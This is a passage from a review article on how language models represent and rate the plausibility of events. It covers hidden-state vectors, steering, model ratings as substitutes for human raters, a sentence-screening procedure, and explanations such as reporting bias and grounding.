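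The prediction from probability used one number per sentence and the prediction from the vectors used three, which gives the vectors an advantage. This advantage can't explain the whole result, because predictions from three random directions and from three principal components were worse than those from the vectors. The regression is fitted to the human answers, so it shows that the hidden states contain enough information to predict those answers, not that the model would give the same answers itself.

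Leaving out any of the three vectors made the predictions significantly worse for the four-way sorting, but leaving out one made no significant difference for the two studies with only two possible answers. These results bear on whether inconceivable events differ from impossible ones in degree or in kind. If the models represented all the distinctions as positions on one scale of likelihood, the three vectors would be largely interchangeable.

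Lepori and colleagues then compared the vector scores with people's ratings of many other properties of sentences. Scores on the probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with how likely people thought the events were. Scores on the improbable–impossible vector correlated with several ratings, including how likely the event was, how easily people could picture the sentence, whether it made sense and how grammatical it was. Scores on the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with how easy the sentence was to imagine and how much it made people think of physical objects and places.

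The researchers suggest that people, too, may separate the impossible from the inconceivable by trying to imagine the event. People can picture a cake inside a freezer, even though it will never bake there, but it is hard to picture anything inside a sigh. The idea has a long history in philosophy, and an experiment could test it.

The correlation may have a simpler cause, though. The vector comes from sentences in which the inconceivable ending is an abstract word and the impossible ending is usually a concrete one, so it may mostly reflect how concrete the words are. Concrete words are easier to picture whether or not the event makes sense. Testing this would require inconceivable sentences made entirely of concrete words and impossible ones that involve abstract words.

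### Whether models know more than their probabilities show

The evidence suggests that a researcher with labelled examples can recover the difference between possible and impossible events from a model's hidden states, even when the model gives the impossible sentence the higher probability. It doesn't establish that the model knows, for example, that a microscope can't fund research.

A classifier with thousands of weights can find chance patterns in almost any set of labels. Li and Kim controlled for this by building vectors the same way from sentences with shuffled labels. They counted a vector as successful only if it was significantly more accurate than the shuffled version, by at least 5 percentage points. The vectors of Lepori and colleagues pass a comparable test, because they also work on sentence sets with other kinds of violation and do better than random directions.

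Even a vector that works on new sentences may track something other than plausibility, such as grammar, since nonsensical sentences can also seem badly formed. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary sentences and on versions damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probes judged grammar better than sentence probability did, but they did substantially worse than probability on the plausibility pairs of Kauf and colleagues, so plausibility is not simply the same signal as grammar.

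Li and Kim found some overlap between vectors for grammar and vectors for properties unrelated to it, such as plausibility and truth. They tested the grammar vectors on sentences that differed in those other properties, and the other vectors on sentences that differed in grammar. About 11 per cent of these tests succeeded in either direction, compared with 56 per cent when they tested grammar vectors on other points of grammar.

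Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict a sentence's average log probability per token from the hidden state at its last token, and it explained 51 to 68 per cent of the variance. Another possibility, therefore, is that a plausibility vector measures probability indirectly. The microscope sentences are evidence against this, because the vector and the probability give opposite results for them.

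Li and Kim ran a more direct test for grammar. They built vectors from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a vector based on probability would point the wrong way. Accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. Lepori and colleagues did not run the same test for plausibility, which would use vectors built from pairs in which the impossible event has the higher probability.

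Comparing what a model represents with the probabilities it assigns can also mislead, because the vector and the probability come from different points in processing a sentence. A left-to-right model assigns "microscope" a probability before processing the word, when the topic still makes it a good guess. The vector uses the hidden state at the full stop, after the model has processed the whole sentence, and that state can affect only the probabilities of later words. A model may therefore favour "microscope" and only afterwards represent the sentence as absurd.

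If so, the information should appear in the model's later output, such as its answer when asked whether the event is possible. Lepori and colleagues compared their vectors only with sentence probability, not with such answers. The vectors may therefore only be outperforming a poor measure of what the model knows, and a well-chosen question might reveal the same information.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on economic statistics. A linear formula fitted to the models' hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often gave better estimates than their written answers, especially for less common statistics. This was true even of a model that reasons at length before answering.

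*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a stricter comparison, testing how much a model's hidden states improve predictions of its mistakes beyond the combined signals from its output. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised this chance by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On questions about whether an identifier exists in a database, the gains were below 0.005 because the output signals were already close to perfect.

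In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged hidden-state differences between right and wrong answers to quiz questions, much as Lepori and colleagues did with events. They reported that the resulting direction chose the right answer up to 32 percentage points more often than log probability did on factual questions. They have since renamed the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which reverses the original conclusion, so the early figures are not evidence that models have hidden knowledge of plausibility either.

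### What steering adds

A direction that a researcher can decode might not affect what the model does. To test this, Lepori and colleagues used a technique called steering, which changes a model's hidden states, on two small models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). They wrote 30 new sentence beginnings and added a modal difference vector, multiplied by five, to the hidden states in the chosen layer while the model continued the text.

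Without steering, Gemma continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Steering it towards impossible events produced continuations such as "song" and "video game", and steering it towards inconceivable events produced "smile" and "team". Other cases were less convincing. Llama's continuations still had people hitting a ball with a bat or a club when it was steered towards inconceivable events. Steering Gemma towards impossible events produced a laser for measuring furniture, which is a normal tool for the job. Some continuations also contained stray fragments of web code.

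The researchers measured the effect of steering by the surprisal of the new continuations, meaning how unlikely they were under the unsteered model. Surprisal was lowest without steering and generally rose as they steered towards improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. Unlike decoding alone, this shows that later layers respond to the vectors. Lepori and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it has two gaps.

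Almost any large disturbance of the hidden states would make a model's output more surprising, but the researchers compared steering only with no steering. The order of the results could be due to vector length alone, because the vector for inconceivable events may be the longest and so disturb the model most. A better test would compare these vectors with random vectors of the same length and ask people to rate whether the continuations are improbable, impossible or nonsensical.

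Steering also shows only that a model can respond to the vector, not that it uses this direction when it scores ordinary sentences. Researchers could test this by removing the direction from the hidden states and measuring whether the model still gives a teacher buying a laptop a higher probability than a laptop buying a teacher. If the difference stayed the same, the probabilities would depend on something else. If it shrank while the model still handled grammar normally, that would be much stronger evidence than steering that the model uses a representation of plausibility.

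It is unclear whether the results extend to other events and models. The vectors transferred to wings and microscopes, but no one has tested them on events that break no requirement of the verb and no simple law, such as a man being killed twice or a sweater full of water serving as a pillow. If the vectors worked on those events, the result would be harder to explain by a few learned categories of words. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and researchers outside the companies can't repeat the tests on the strongest current models without access to their hidden states.

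## Using model ratings in place of human raters

Psycholinguists can use a model's plausibility ratings without settling what the model represents internally. They usually pretest an experiment's sentences on a separate group of people, and they often have to repeat the pretest after revising the sentences. A model that rated sentences as people do could replace these raters.

Amouyal and colleagues give an example from reading research. Readers may be slower on "The photographer that the manager sent was helpful" than on "The contract that the manager sent was helpful", perhaps because two people are easier to confuse than a person and a thing. The comparison is fair only if a manager is about as likely to send a photographer as a contract. Researchers therefore use ratings to drop pairs whose sentences differ in plausibility. They also use them to drop sentences that are too implausible,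 or too plausible if the experiment needs odd ones.

### An early test with GPT-4

Amouyal and colleagues tested these uses in 2024 on four sets of sentences that people had also rated. They had each of several models rate every sentence 20 times on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4 when its prompt included rated examples similar to the test sentences. The ceiling is calculated from the split-half correlation, as described earlier.

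| Sentences | Example | Human ratings per sentence | Split-half correlation | Ceiling | GPT-4 | GPT-4 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pairs with embedded questions | The park ranger documented which hunter the eagle had shot | 30 | 0.943 | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.621 |
| 491 sentences from a reading benchmark | The suspect changed the file | About 20 | 0.898 | 0.973 | 0.852 | 0.883 |
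| 48 sets of four passives | The shirt had been recently sharpened | 10 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.723 |
| 50 simple, plausible sentences | The nurse fetched the intern | 40 | 0.912 | 0.977 | 0.778 | 0.525 |

GPT-4 did far better than any other model on the embedded questions, where GPT-3.5 reached 0.517 and the best open model 0.379. Amouyal and colleagues suspect that the sentence structure is too rare. But these sentences are also role reversals between living participants, which Kauf and colleagues found hard for models of that period.

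GPT-4 was good at removing implausible sentences. The researchers converted its ratings to the human scale with a straight line fitted to the other three sets, then applied a cut-off. They measured precision, the share of accepted sentences that people found plausible, and recall, the share of all plausible sentences that the model accepted. On the embedded questions and the reading benchmark, precision was very high even when the model kept most of the sentences. On the passives, it could keep about half of them with a precision of 0.8 to 0.9, so up to one in five accepted sentences would still be implausible. Removing sentences that were too plausible was easier.

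The models failed at judging whether pairs such as "The nurse fetched the patient" and "The nurse fetched the intern" were matched in plausibility. With human ratings, researchers usually run a t-test and drop a pair if its two sentences differ significantly. Amouyal and colleagues looked for a cut-off on the difference between the model's two ratings that would accept the same pairs. Precision quickly fell to between 0.40 and 0.45, and the best F1, a combination of precision and recall with a maximum of 1, was 0.55. The cut-off for that score was 3.69 points, and the largest possible difference was 6, so it probably accepted nearly every pair. Accepting all 40 pairs would give an F1 of 0.55 if 15 of them were truly matched.

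The paper concludes that even GPT-4 can't make such fine distinctions, but the test it describes used GPT-3.5, which had the highest correlation on this set (0.792, with a more general prompt). GPT-4 might have done better, though its slightly lower correlation is no reason to expect that.

The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task. When they fine-tuned GPT-4 on three of the sets and tested it on the fourth, its correlation with human ratings fell in three cases out of four. Training on ratings of the same kind seems to work better. Conde and colleagues used it to raise the correlation for the familiarity of English words from 0.8 to 0.9. But psycholinguists tend to write sentences with unusual structures, so they will rarely have closely matching ratings to train on.

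### Why a high correlation can go with poor matching

A correlation of 0.79 over the whole set seems hard to reconcile with one of only 0.312 between the human and model *differences* within pairs. The two are compatible because researchers write the sentences of such a pair to be similar. Suppose the model's rating is the human rating plus an error, and let v be the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the human ratings. The correlation over all the sentences is then

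r = 1 / √(1 + v).

Now take the difference between the two ratings in each pair. If the human ratings of the two sentences correlate at ρ across pairs, most of what they share cancels out, but the errors don't cancel. The correlation between the human and model differences is

r(difference) = 1 / √(1 + v / (1 − ρ)).

An r of 0.79 implies a v of about 0.60. The correlation between the differences then falls to 0.50 if ρ is 0.8 and to 0.38 if ρ is 0.9, the latter not far above the observed value. The calculation ignores noise in the human ratings and assumes that the model's errors on the two sentences are unrelated.

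Subtracting the pair average improved the correlation for log probabilities earlier because the two sentences in each pair differed sharply in plausibility but shared irrelevant properties, such as rare words. The sentences in a matched pair share their plausibility, so subtracting the average would remove it.

The size of the model's errors also matters. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 40 ratings per sentence give the difference between two means a standard error of 0.34, so a t-test would reject a pair whose means differ by about 0.7 points. A model whose ratings are often off by a point can separate a sentence rated 2 from one rated 6, but it can't reliably separate one rated 5.4 from one rated 6.1.

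### Later tests

By August 2026, GPT-5.1 could stand in for a single rater on Baghel and colleagues' four-step sets, where it passed their version of the annotator test. It did less well against the majority of the eight human raters, who gave 960 ratings in all.

| Intended grade | Sentences where GPT-5.1 matched the human majority |
|---|---|
| Clearly plausible | 90% |
| Somewhat plausible | 30% |
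| Somewhat implausible | 53% |
| Clearly implausible | 93% |

In 94 per cent of the disagreements, the ratings differed by one step. The disagreements were concentrated on sentences that people had also found hard to judge. The 2024 test had found the same weakness with close cases. None of these later studies repeated the matched-pair test, so it is unclear how much current models have improved on it.

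As an alternative to prompting, Baghel and colleagues ranked the four sentences of each set by their probability in Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters. This put 41 per cent of the sentences in their intended grade, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The best variant, which described the event first and then measured the probability of each person as the one doing it, reached 48 per cent. Prompted models scored between 58 and 68 per cent, but the comparison is biased in their favour because the prompt included the criteria used to write the sentences.

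The second alternative was a majority vote. On the "somewhat implausible" sentences, a vote among the six best combinations of model and setting got 48 per cent right, while the best single combination got 57 per cent. All 11 combinations tested got the same five of the 30 sentences wrong. Adding models doesn't help when they make the same mistakes, though the intended grade may have been wrong for some of these sentences.

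Research on metaphors has tested whether model ratings can replace human ratings in an actual analysis. In *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026) had eight open models, ranging from 15 to 685 billion parameters, rate 300 two-word metaphors such as "sharp mind". The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations between the eight models' ratings and human ratings, for all 300 metaphors and for 24 of them used in an earlier experiment.

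| Property | All 300 | The 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, in a sentence | 0.58 to 0.77 | 0.10 to 0.65 |
| How metaphorical the phrase is | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.30 to 0.72 |
| Concreteness | 0.44 to 0.60 | 0.06 to 0.59 |
| Aptness, in a sentence | 0.24 to 0.46 | −0.09 to 0.29 |

Aptness is how well the image suits the thing described. Plausibility also depends on how the parts of a phrase fit together, so it may be closer to aptness than to familiarity. The models' ratings were mostly very stable over three runs, and often more consistent than the averages of human raters, even where they agreed poorly with people. Stability is therefore not evidence of accuracy. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

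Pissani and colleagues then repeated the analysis of the earlier experiment with the models' ratings in place of the human ones. With human ratings, apt metaphors led to more correct answers and faster responses, and concrete metaphors led to slower responses. One model reproduced the effect on correct answers, three reproduced the faster responses to apt metaphors, and none reproduced the slower responses to concrete ones.

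A study with more items had better results. Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, collected ratings of 687 Italian and English metaphors from three GPT models. The ratings predicted people's response times to 64 of the metaphors and their brain responses to 252 about as strongly as human ratings did. Mangiaterra and colleagues conclude that larger GPT models can replace or supplement human raters for metaphors, though they advise some caution about imagery and physical experience. The two studies differ in models, properties and number of items, but 24 items are probably too few when the ratings are only roughly right.

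### Ratings the model may have memorized

A model may agree with published ratings because it saw them in training, in which case the agreement is weak evidence that it would match human ratings of new sentences. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) shows that this worry is realistic. In tests of 21 models on four well-known psychological questionnaires, the models could recall the questions, score the answers, and adjust their own answers to reach a target score.

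Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, offer the most detailed reply. They asked three GPT models and a Gemini model to rate 390 words on 11 properties, such as concreteness and humour, ten times each. Four findings count against recall:

- The models answered almost entirely in whole or half points, although the prompt allowed decimals and the published averages have several. Only the average of the ten answers came close to the human average.
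- Agreement was lower for properties with a vague definition, on which people also disagreed. Someone looking up answers would have no such difficulty.
- In a second experiment, on how strongly words involve sight or the mouth, the other words in the list changed the ratings. Lists that grouped words with similar ratings raised the average correlation from 0.35 to 0.61 for sight and from 0.46 to 0.59 for the mouth. The original lists should have been the better cue for recall.
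- Researchers have published large collections of the time people take to read words aloud. The models' estimates explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance in these times, while four simple properties of the words, including length and frequency, explained 34 per cent.

These findings make word-for-word recall unlikely, but the published ratings could still nudge the model towards the right answer for words it has seen.

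Conde and colleagues recommend collecting new ratings, which a model can't have memorized. The people in the study by Baghel and colleagues almost certainly gave their ratings after GPT-5.1's training had ended, so its agreement with them can't come from memorization. Conde and colleagues also suggest using ratings published after the model's stated training cut-off, or software that detects memorized text. These methods are less certain, because outsiders can't verify the cut-off and the software can miss cases. With a fully open model, researchers can search the training data for the ratings.

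### Narrower answers than people give

Even at a high temperature of 1.5, the GPT models in the 2024 study gave nearly the same rating every time, while people's ratings varied widely. Later studies of other kinds of question also found less variation in the models' answers. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), which compares model and human answers in four collections of survey and experimental data, the models used fewer points of the scale than people did on 75 to 99 per cent of the items. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a typical model's answers to two workplace questionnaires had about half the standard deviation of people's answers.

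Amouyal and colleagues suggest that one answer from a model is like an average over N people, because the model learned from many authors. If human ratings of a sentence have variance σ² and the model's have variance σ²/N, dividing the human variance by the model's gives N. With a human standard deviation of 1.5 and a model standard deviation of 0.3, N would be 25. That doesn't make the model's rating as accurate as an average of 25 people, since its errors don't cancel out.

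A second explanation comes from *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), in which a model gave the highest possible rating on every trial with the word "only". Raising the temperature spreads answers out only if the model gives several of them a reasonable probability. When almost all the probability is on one answer, repeated sampling will nearly always return it.

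This is also why researchers can't run the usual t-test on model ratings. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and 20 ratings per sentence, a difference of 0.2 points would be significant. With 2,000 ratings, almost any difference would be, so the result would depend on how many times the researcher had queried the model.

If a model's ratings vary too little, this does little harm when researchers screen items by average rating, but it matters if they want to know how much people disagree or how many participants an experiment needs. Kello and colleagues found that words with more variable ratings from models tended to have more variable ratings from people, but the correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.5.

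Researchers have tried to widen the distributions of model ratings. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers in words instead of giving a number, and software maps the text to the scale. Describing a person for the model to imitate has helped less. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), the model almost never chose the lowest answer on the scale, and adding relevant personal details raised the rate only to about 1.3 per cent, less than a tenth of the human rate. When told that someone didn't do something, the model tended to answer "not really" instead of "not at all". On a plausibility scale, the same tendency would lead a model to rate impossible events as merely unlikely.

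### Differences between groups of raters

An average can also hide differences between groups. Raters in Madrid would probably find a family eating dinner at ten in the evening more plausible than raters in Oslo would. A researcher who recruits people from both cities can see the difference, but a model asked for a rating gives one number, and it is unclear whose judgement that number is closest to. As *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) points out, human ratings come from people with different backgrounds, while repeated model ratings all come from the same model.

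Telling a model which group to answer for has had mixed results, according to *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a paper on using models to try out experiments before people take part. In one study it reviews, models given social and demographic descriptions reproduced the answers of the corresponding groups. In another, the same descriptions produced very different answers in different models, and only one model showed the expected result that economists are less influenced than other people by how a choice is worded.

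Conde and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows whether models can capture individual differences. This uncertainty matters little for a study that recruits students at one university, if the researcher checks the model against similar students. It matters more for studies of children, older people or speakers of a minority dialect, who are also the hardest to recruit.

### The case for and against substitution

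The case for replacing human raters with models rests on cost and on results like those of Mangiaterra and colleagues. In 2024, 20 GPT-4 ratings of a sentence cost about two cents. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) repeated two linguistic studies with GPT-4o-mini and found good agreement with people in one. In one comparison, the model also did better than the human participants in every condition. Better performance would help a researcher who needed correct answers, but it makes the model a poor replacement for people in a study of what people do.

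In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue against replacing human participants with models. When they reworded questions slightly in ways that greatly changed the meaning, the models' answers diverged from people's. This happened even with Centaur, a model trained further on data from psychological experiments. The finding matters for plausibility ratings because a role reversal also changes a sentence's meaning greatly with only a slight change in wording. They conclude that researchers must check a model against people for every new application.

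Researchers also can't assume that the newest or largest model will agree best with people. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) compared ratings of "if" sentences and found no significant overall correlation between GPT-5's ratings and people's, while two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did best. Conde and colleagues got worse results with GPT-4.5 than with the older GPT-4o.

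A further objection of principle is that model ratings only predict human judgement, whereas human ratings measure it by definition. Conde and colleagues accept this but still see a use for the predictions as a supplement to human data, not a replacement. They advise against relying on model ratings for any item that people haven't rated.

When researchers use a model's plausibility ratings to screen candidate sentences, it is much safer to let the model discard candidates than to let it approve the final materials. If the model wrongly rejects a good sentence, the researcher has to write another, but a bad sentence that it wrongly accepts may distort the results of the experiment.

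Model ratings can also supplement a small group of human raters, but the gain is limited. In *ACORN* (2024), which examined ratings of explanation quality, adding a model as an extra rater helped only when there were fewer than three people, and two people plus a model did worse than three people. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many human ratings a study still needs when it combines them with a model's.

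### A procedure for screening sentences

The following procedure uses a model where the evidence for it is good and people where it isn't.

1. **Collect a human sample.** Choose sentences from the new materials that cover the whole range of plausibility and have people rate them. Amouyal and colleagues simulate a sample of a tenth of the sentences, or at least 15, but 15 is too few to choose between models: an observed correlation of 0.85 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95. With 80 sentences the range is 0.77 to 0.90.
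2. **Check the human ratings.** Conde and colleagues suggest starting with 12 raters and adding more if the reliability is below 0.8. Their worked example says that a reliability of 0.6 calls for about 19 raters, but the Spearman–Brown formula gives 32. They also advise checking that nobody's ratings match a popular chatbot better than they match the other raters, since online participants may be using one.
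3. **Choose the model and prompt on half of the sample.** Include smaller and older models, and keep the instructions close to those the human raters received. Then measure agreement on the other half, to avoid overstating it.
4. **Compare the agreement with the noise ceiling.** A reliability of 0.8 gives a ceiling of 0.89, so a correlation of 0.80 would be good and one of 0.50 would not. Look separately at the sentences near the planned cut-off, where a high overall correlation can hide large errors.
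5. **Let the model discard the clear failures.** Convert its ratings to the human scale using the sample, and set the cut-off so that doubtful sentences stay in.
6. **Have people rate what remains, above all the matched pairs.** A t-test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two sentences are equally plausible, and with few raters almost every pair will pass. It is better to decide in advance what difference would matter, say one point, and to keep a pair only if the 90 per cent confidence interval of its difference lies within that limit. With 40 ratings per sentence and a standard deviation of 1.5, a pair passes if the observed difference is below about 0.45.
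7. **Save the ratings with the exact model version, the prompt and the settings.** If the provider changes or withdraws the model, repeat the check against people before using its successor.

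## Explanations for the disagreements

The reasons a model's scores differ from people's ratings matter more for studying what models can learn about events from text than for screening sentences. Researchers have proposed that text describes the world inaccurately and that it leaves out what people learn by seeing and acting. They have also proposed that probability is the wrong measure of plausibility, that models predict quickly while people have time to deliberate, and that human ratings depend on the task and the raters. These explanations are compatible, and each fits some disagreements better than others.

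### Texts misreport the world

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compares how often people write about things with how often those things happen. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears nearly five times as often as "hugged" and nearly four times as often as "breathed". "Was late" appears 15 times as often as "was on time". For traffic accidents, the paper compares the texts with official figures.

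| Vehicle | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the texts also cover other years and countries. It shows how reporting bias can reverse the order of two events. For any two events,

log(ratio in text) = log(ratio in the world) + log(ratio of reporting rates).

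Motorcycles crashed about 1,220 times as often as planes, but each plane crash got about 2,740 times as many mentions as each motorcycle crash. Plane crashes therefore appear more often in text. In natural logarithms, the ratio of motorcycle to plane crash mentions is 7.1 − 7.9 = −0.8.

Reporting bias reverses the order of two events only when it outweighs the real difference in how often they happen. It should therefore do the most harm when both events happen and neither is far more common, and the least when one of them never happens. Kauf and colleagues offer this as a reason why their models struggled with unlikely events but not with impossible ones. Texts mention unlikely events more often than they happen would justify, but hardly ever mention impossible ones, such as a laptop buying a teacher.

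Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to speakers leaving out what their listeners already know, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, and talking about what interests people. People rarely mention that a man has two legs, but reports of a forest fire do mention burnt homes, even when the damage is predictable. The bias also varies with the kind of text, since sports pages and business news overreport different things.

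People often leave common events unsaid and write about rare ones, and language models inherit some of this reporting bias. Shwartz and Choi's *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020) found that models estimated the plausibility of common but unspoken events better than text counts did, but overestimated that of very rare ones.

Colour allows a cleaner test, because people can say what colour things usually are. In books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had crowd workers rate how often 521 objects come in each of 11 colours. The models they tested, all small by later standards, matched the colour frequencies in text more closely than the crowd workers' ratings. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) extended the comparison to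 other visual properties and found that larger text-only models did no better.

A test of much larger models contradicted that conclusion. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models to complete sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". The table shows how often each source gave the right colour for the 198 objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots. The prompts for the GPT-3 and PaLM models began with five worked examples.

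| Source | Correct colour |
|---|---|
| Most frequent colour word in books | 43.9% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.4% |
| PaLM (8 billion) | 53.0% |
| PaLM (62 billion) | 73.2% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 80.8% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 82.3% |

The smallest PaLM model's answers correlated more strongly with the book counts (0.61) than with people's judgements (0.51). The largest model's answers correlated more strongly with people's judgements (0.63) than with the book counts (0.57).

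The examples helped a lot. Without them, the largest PaLM model got only 53 per cent right. The counts also cover only colour words directly before the noun, so they miss sentences like "The bananas had turned yellow". A large model may have learned the colour from such sentences, which would still be learning from text, though not from simple counts.

Gordon and Van Durme had already described how text can imply facts it doesn't state. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have some. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Such clues can help a model that is trained to predict every word, and a larger model can presumably use more of them.

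Reporting bias also doesn't explain some of the errors on event sentences. For example, the models prefer a policeman hitting a ball to a policeman hitting a demonstrator because "hit the ball" is a very common phrase. News reports surely mention policemen hitting demonstrators more often, so reporting bias should have helped the models get this right.

Researchers could test reporting bias directly by training two copies of a model, one on ordinary text and one on text that reports events in their true proportions. If both made the same errors on sentences about nannies and boys, reporting bias would not be the cause. Kauf and colleagues similarly suggest, as a remedy, adding training examples to correct the distribution of events.

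### Text lacks what people learn by seeing and acting

According to the grounding argument, some knowledge of the world comes only from contact with it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with an imagined octopus that lives underwater and knows life on land only through language, so it has never seen a banana, however much it has read. The colour studies above take their titles from this octopus.

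The grounding explanation attributes the disagreements to information missing from text, whereas reporting bias distorts information. Gordon and Van Durme note that people learn through physical interaction, often before they can speak, that they can't grab something out of reach or walk through walls. People rarely write such things down. If this gap causes the disagreements, models should do worst on physical events, and training on images should help, but training on more text should not.

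The reply is that language mirrors much of the structure of perception. The best evidence comes from people who have never seen. Kauf and colleagues cite research showing that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals fit the incomplete information in sighted people's language, and that blind people acquire many other visual concepts successfully. Text-only models show a similar pattern. *A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) reviews work that mapped BERT's representations of concrete words onto those of an image-recognition model and found a considerable match. The colour results for PaLM and GPT-3 also support this reply.

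Evidence on word meanings partly supports both sides. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five models rate 766 Mandarin words on ten properties, including perception, movement and emotion. They then tested how well each set of ratings explained how listeners' brain activity followed a storyteller's. Larger models came closer to people, but some differences remained, and the biggest were in animacy, emotion and socialness rather than perception or movement.

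This result fits the grounding argument only if grounding includes what people learn from dealing with each other, as well as what they learn through the senses. Many of the models' errors on event sentences involved social relations, such as scoring a child scolding a principal as more plausible than the reverse. However, texts describe schools and scoldings at length, so it is unclear what a model would gain from experiencing them directly.

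#### What images add

Adding images to training has had mixed results. Paik and colleagues found that CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, was less affected by reporting bias about colour than text-only models, though not free of it. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) reports that models trained on both images and text did better than much larger text-only models at judging plausible colours and shapes, the properties that pictures show most directly.

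Singh and colleagues tested whether training on images changes how a model handles text alone. They compared two families of language models, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, with versions further trained to answer questions about pictures. Each model had to count the rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing, given either as an image or as a list of line coordinates. The two shapes are easy to tell apart by eye but hard to tell apart from coordinates.

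The vision-trained models did well when given the image. When given the coordinates, they did no better than their text-only counterparts, and their hidden states contained no more information about the shapes. Singh and colleagues then trained a model to produce, from the text, the internal states it would have had if it had seen the image. The model improved substantially on the text version, even for drawings more complex than those in the training set.

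If a study found that training on images did not help models judge plausibility sentences, it would be weak evidence against the grounding argument, because the standard training method may fail to carry visual knowledge over to text. The evidence for that failure concerns geometry, though, and judging a sentence about a sweater full of water may require a different kind of knowledge.

Models can still rely on their expectations when they are given images. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, tested models on pictures that deliberately violate common sense. The best model answered about 60 per cent of the questions correctly, and people answered 96 per cent correctly. In *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination* (2026), two older vision-language models struggled with questions about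 everyday situations even when they received a generated picture with each question. The paper attributes this to such models attending too much to the picture and too little to the text.

If a text-only model matched people's ratings of physical events that nobody writes about, that would count strongly against the grounding argument. GPT-3's partial success with the unusual pillows and towels is some evidence of this kind, but it covers only 18 scenarios. Another useful test would be to have people blind from birth rate sentences about visible events. If their ratings matched those of sighted people, sight would not be necessary for the judgement.

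### Probability and plausibility are different quantities

Even if texts reported every event in its true proportion, a sentence's probability would not equal the plausibility of its event, because a model divides an event's probability among all the ways of describing it. If people could describe a teacher buying a laptop in 500 equally likely ways, each wording would get 1/500 of the probability, which lowers its log probability by 6.2. For an event with only five such wordings, the log probability of each would be lowered by 1.6. The difference of 4.6 is almost as large as the 5.77 between the sensible and the reversed laptop sentence in the invented example at the start.

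Disagreement with the ratings may come from the measure rather than from missing knowledge. Kauf and colleagues argue this about their own results, because frequent words alone made many implausible sentences score higher than plausible ones. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) finds that older programs for judging the plausibility of word pairs all made the same assumption, that what is plausible is close to what someone is likely to write. The two correlate, but reporting bias makes them differ.

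If a disagreement comes from the measure, changing the measure should bring the same model closer to people, and this has happened several times. The tuned version of Mistral did much better on the animate-animate pairs with a well-chosen prompt than with log probabilities. Directions in the hidden states predicted people's judgements of possibility far better than sentence probability did.

The measure can't fully explain the disagreements, though. Comparing two sentences made of the same words removes most of the influence of wording, but the models of 2018 to 2023 still made many errors on these comparisons. The classifiers that Kauf and colleagues trained on hidden states don't use the probabilities, and they also did worse at telling unlikely events from likely ones than at telling impossible events from possible ones. Some of the information seems to have been missing from those models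 or hard to extract.

The explanation therefore accounts better for the weak correlations across unrelated sentences than for wrong answers within a pair. If a model failed on the same pairs whether the researcher used its probabilities, answers or hidden states, that would count against the explanation.

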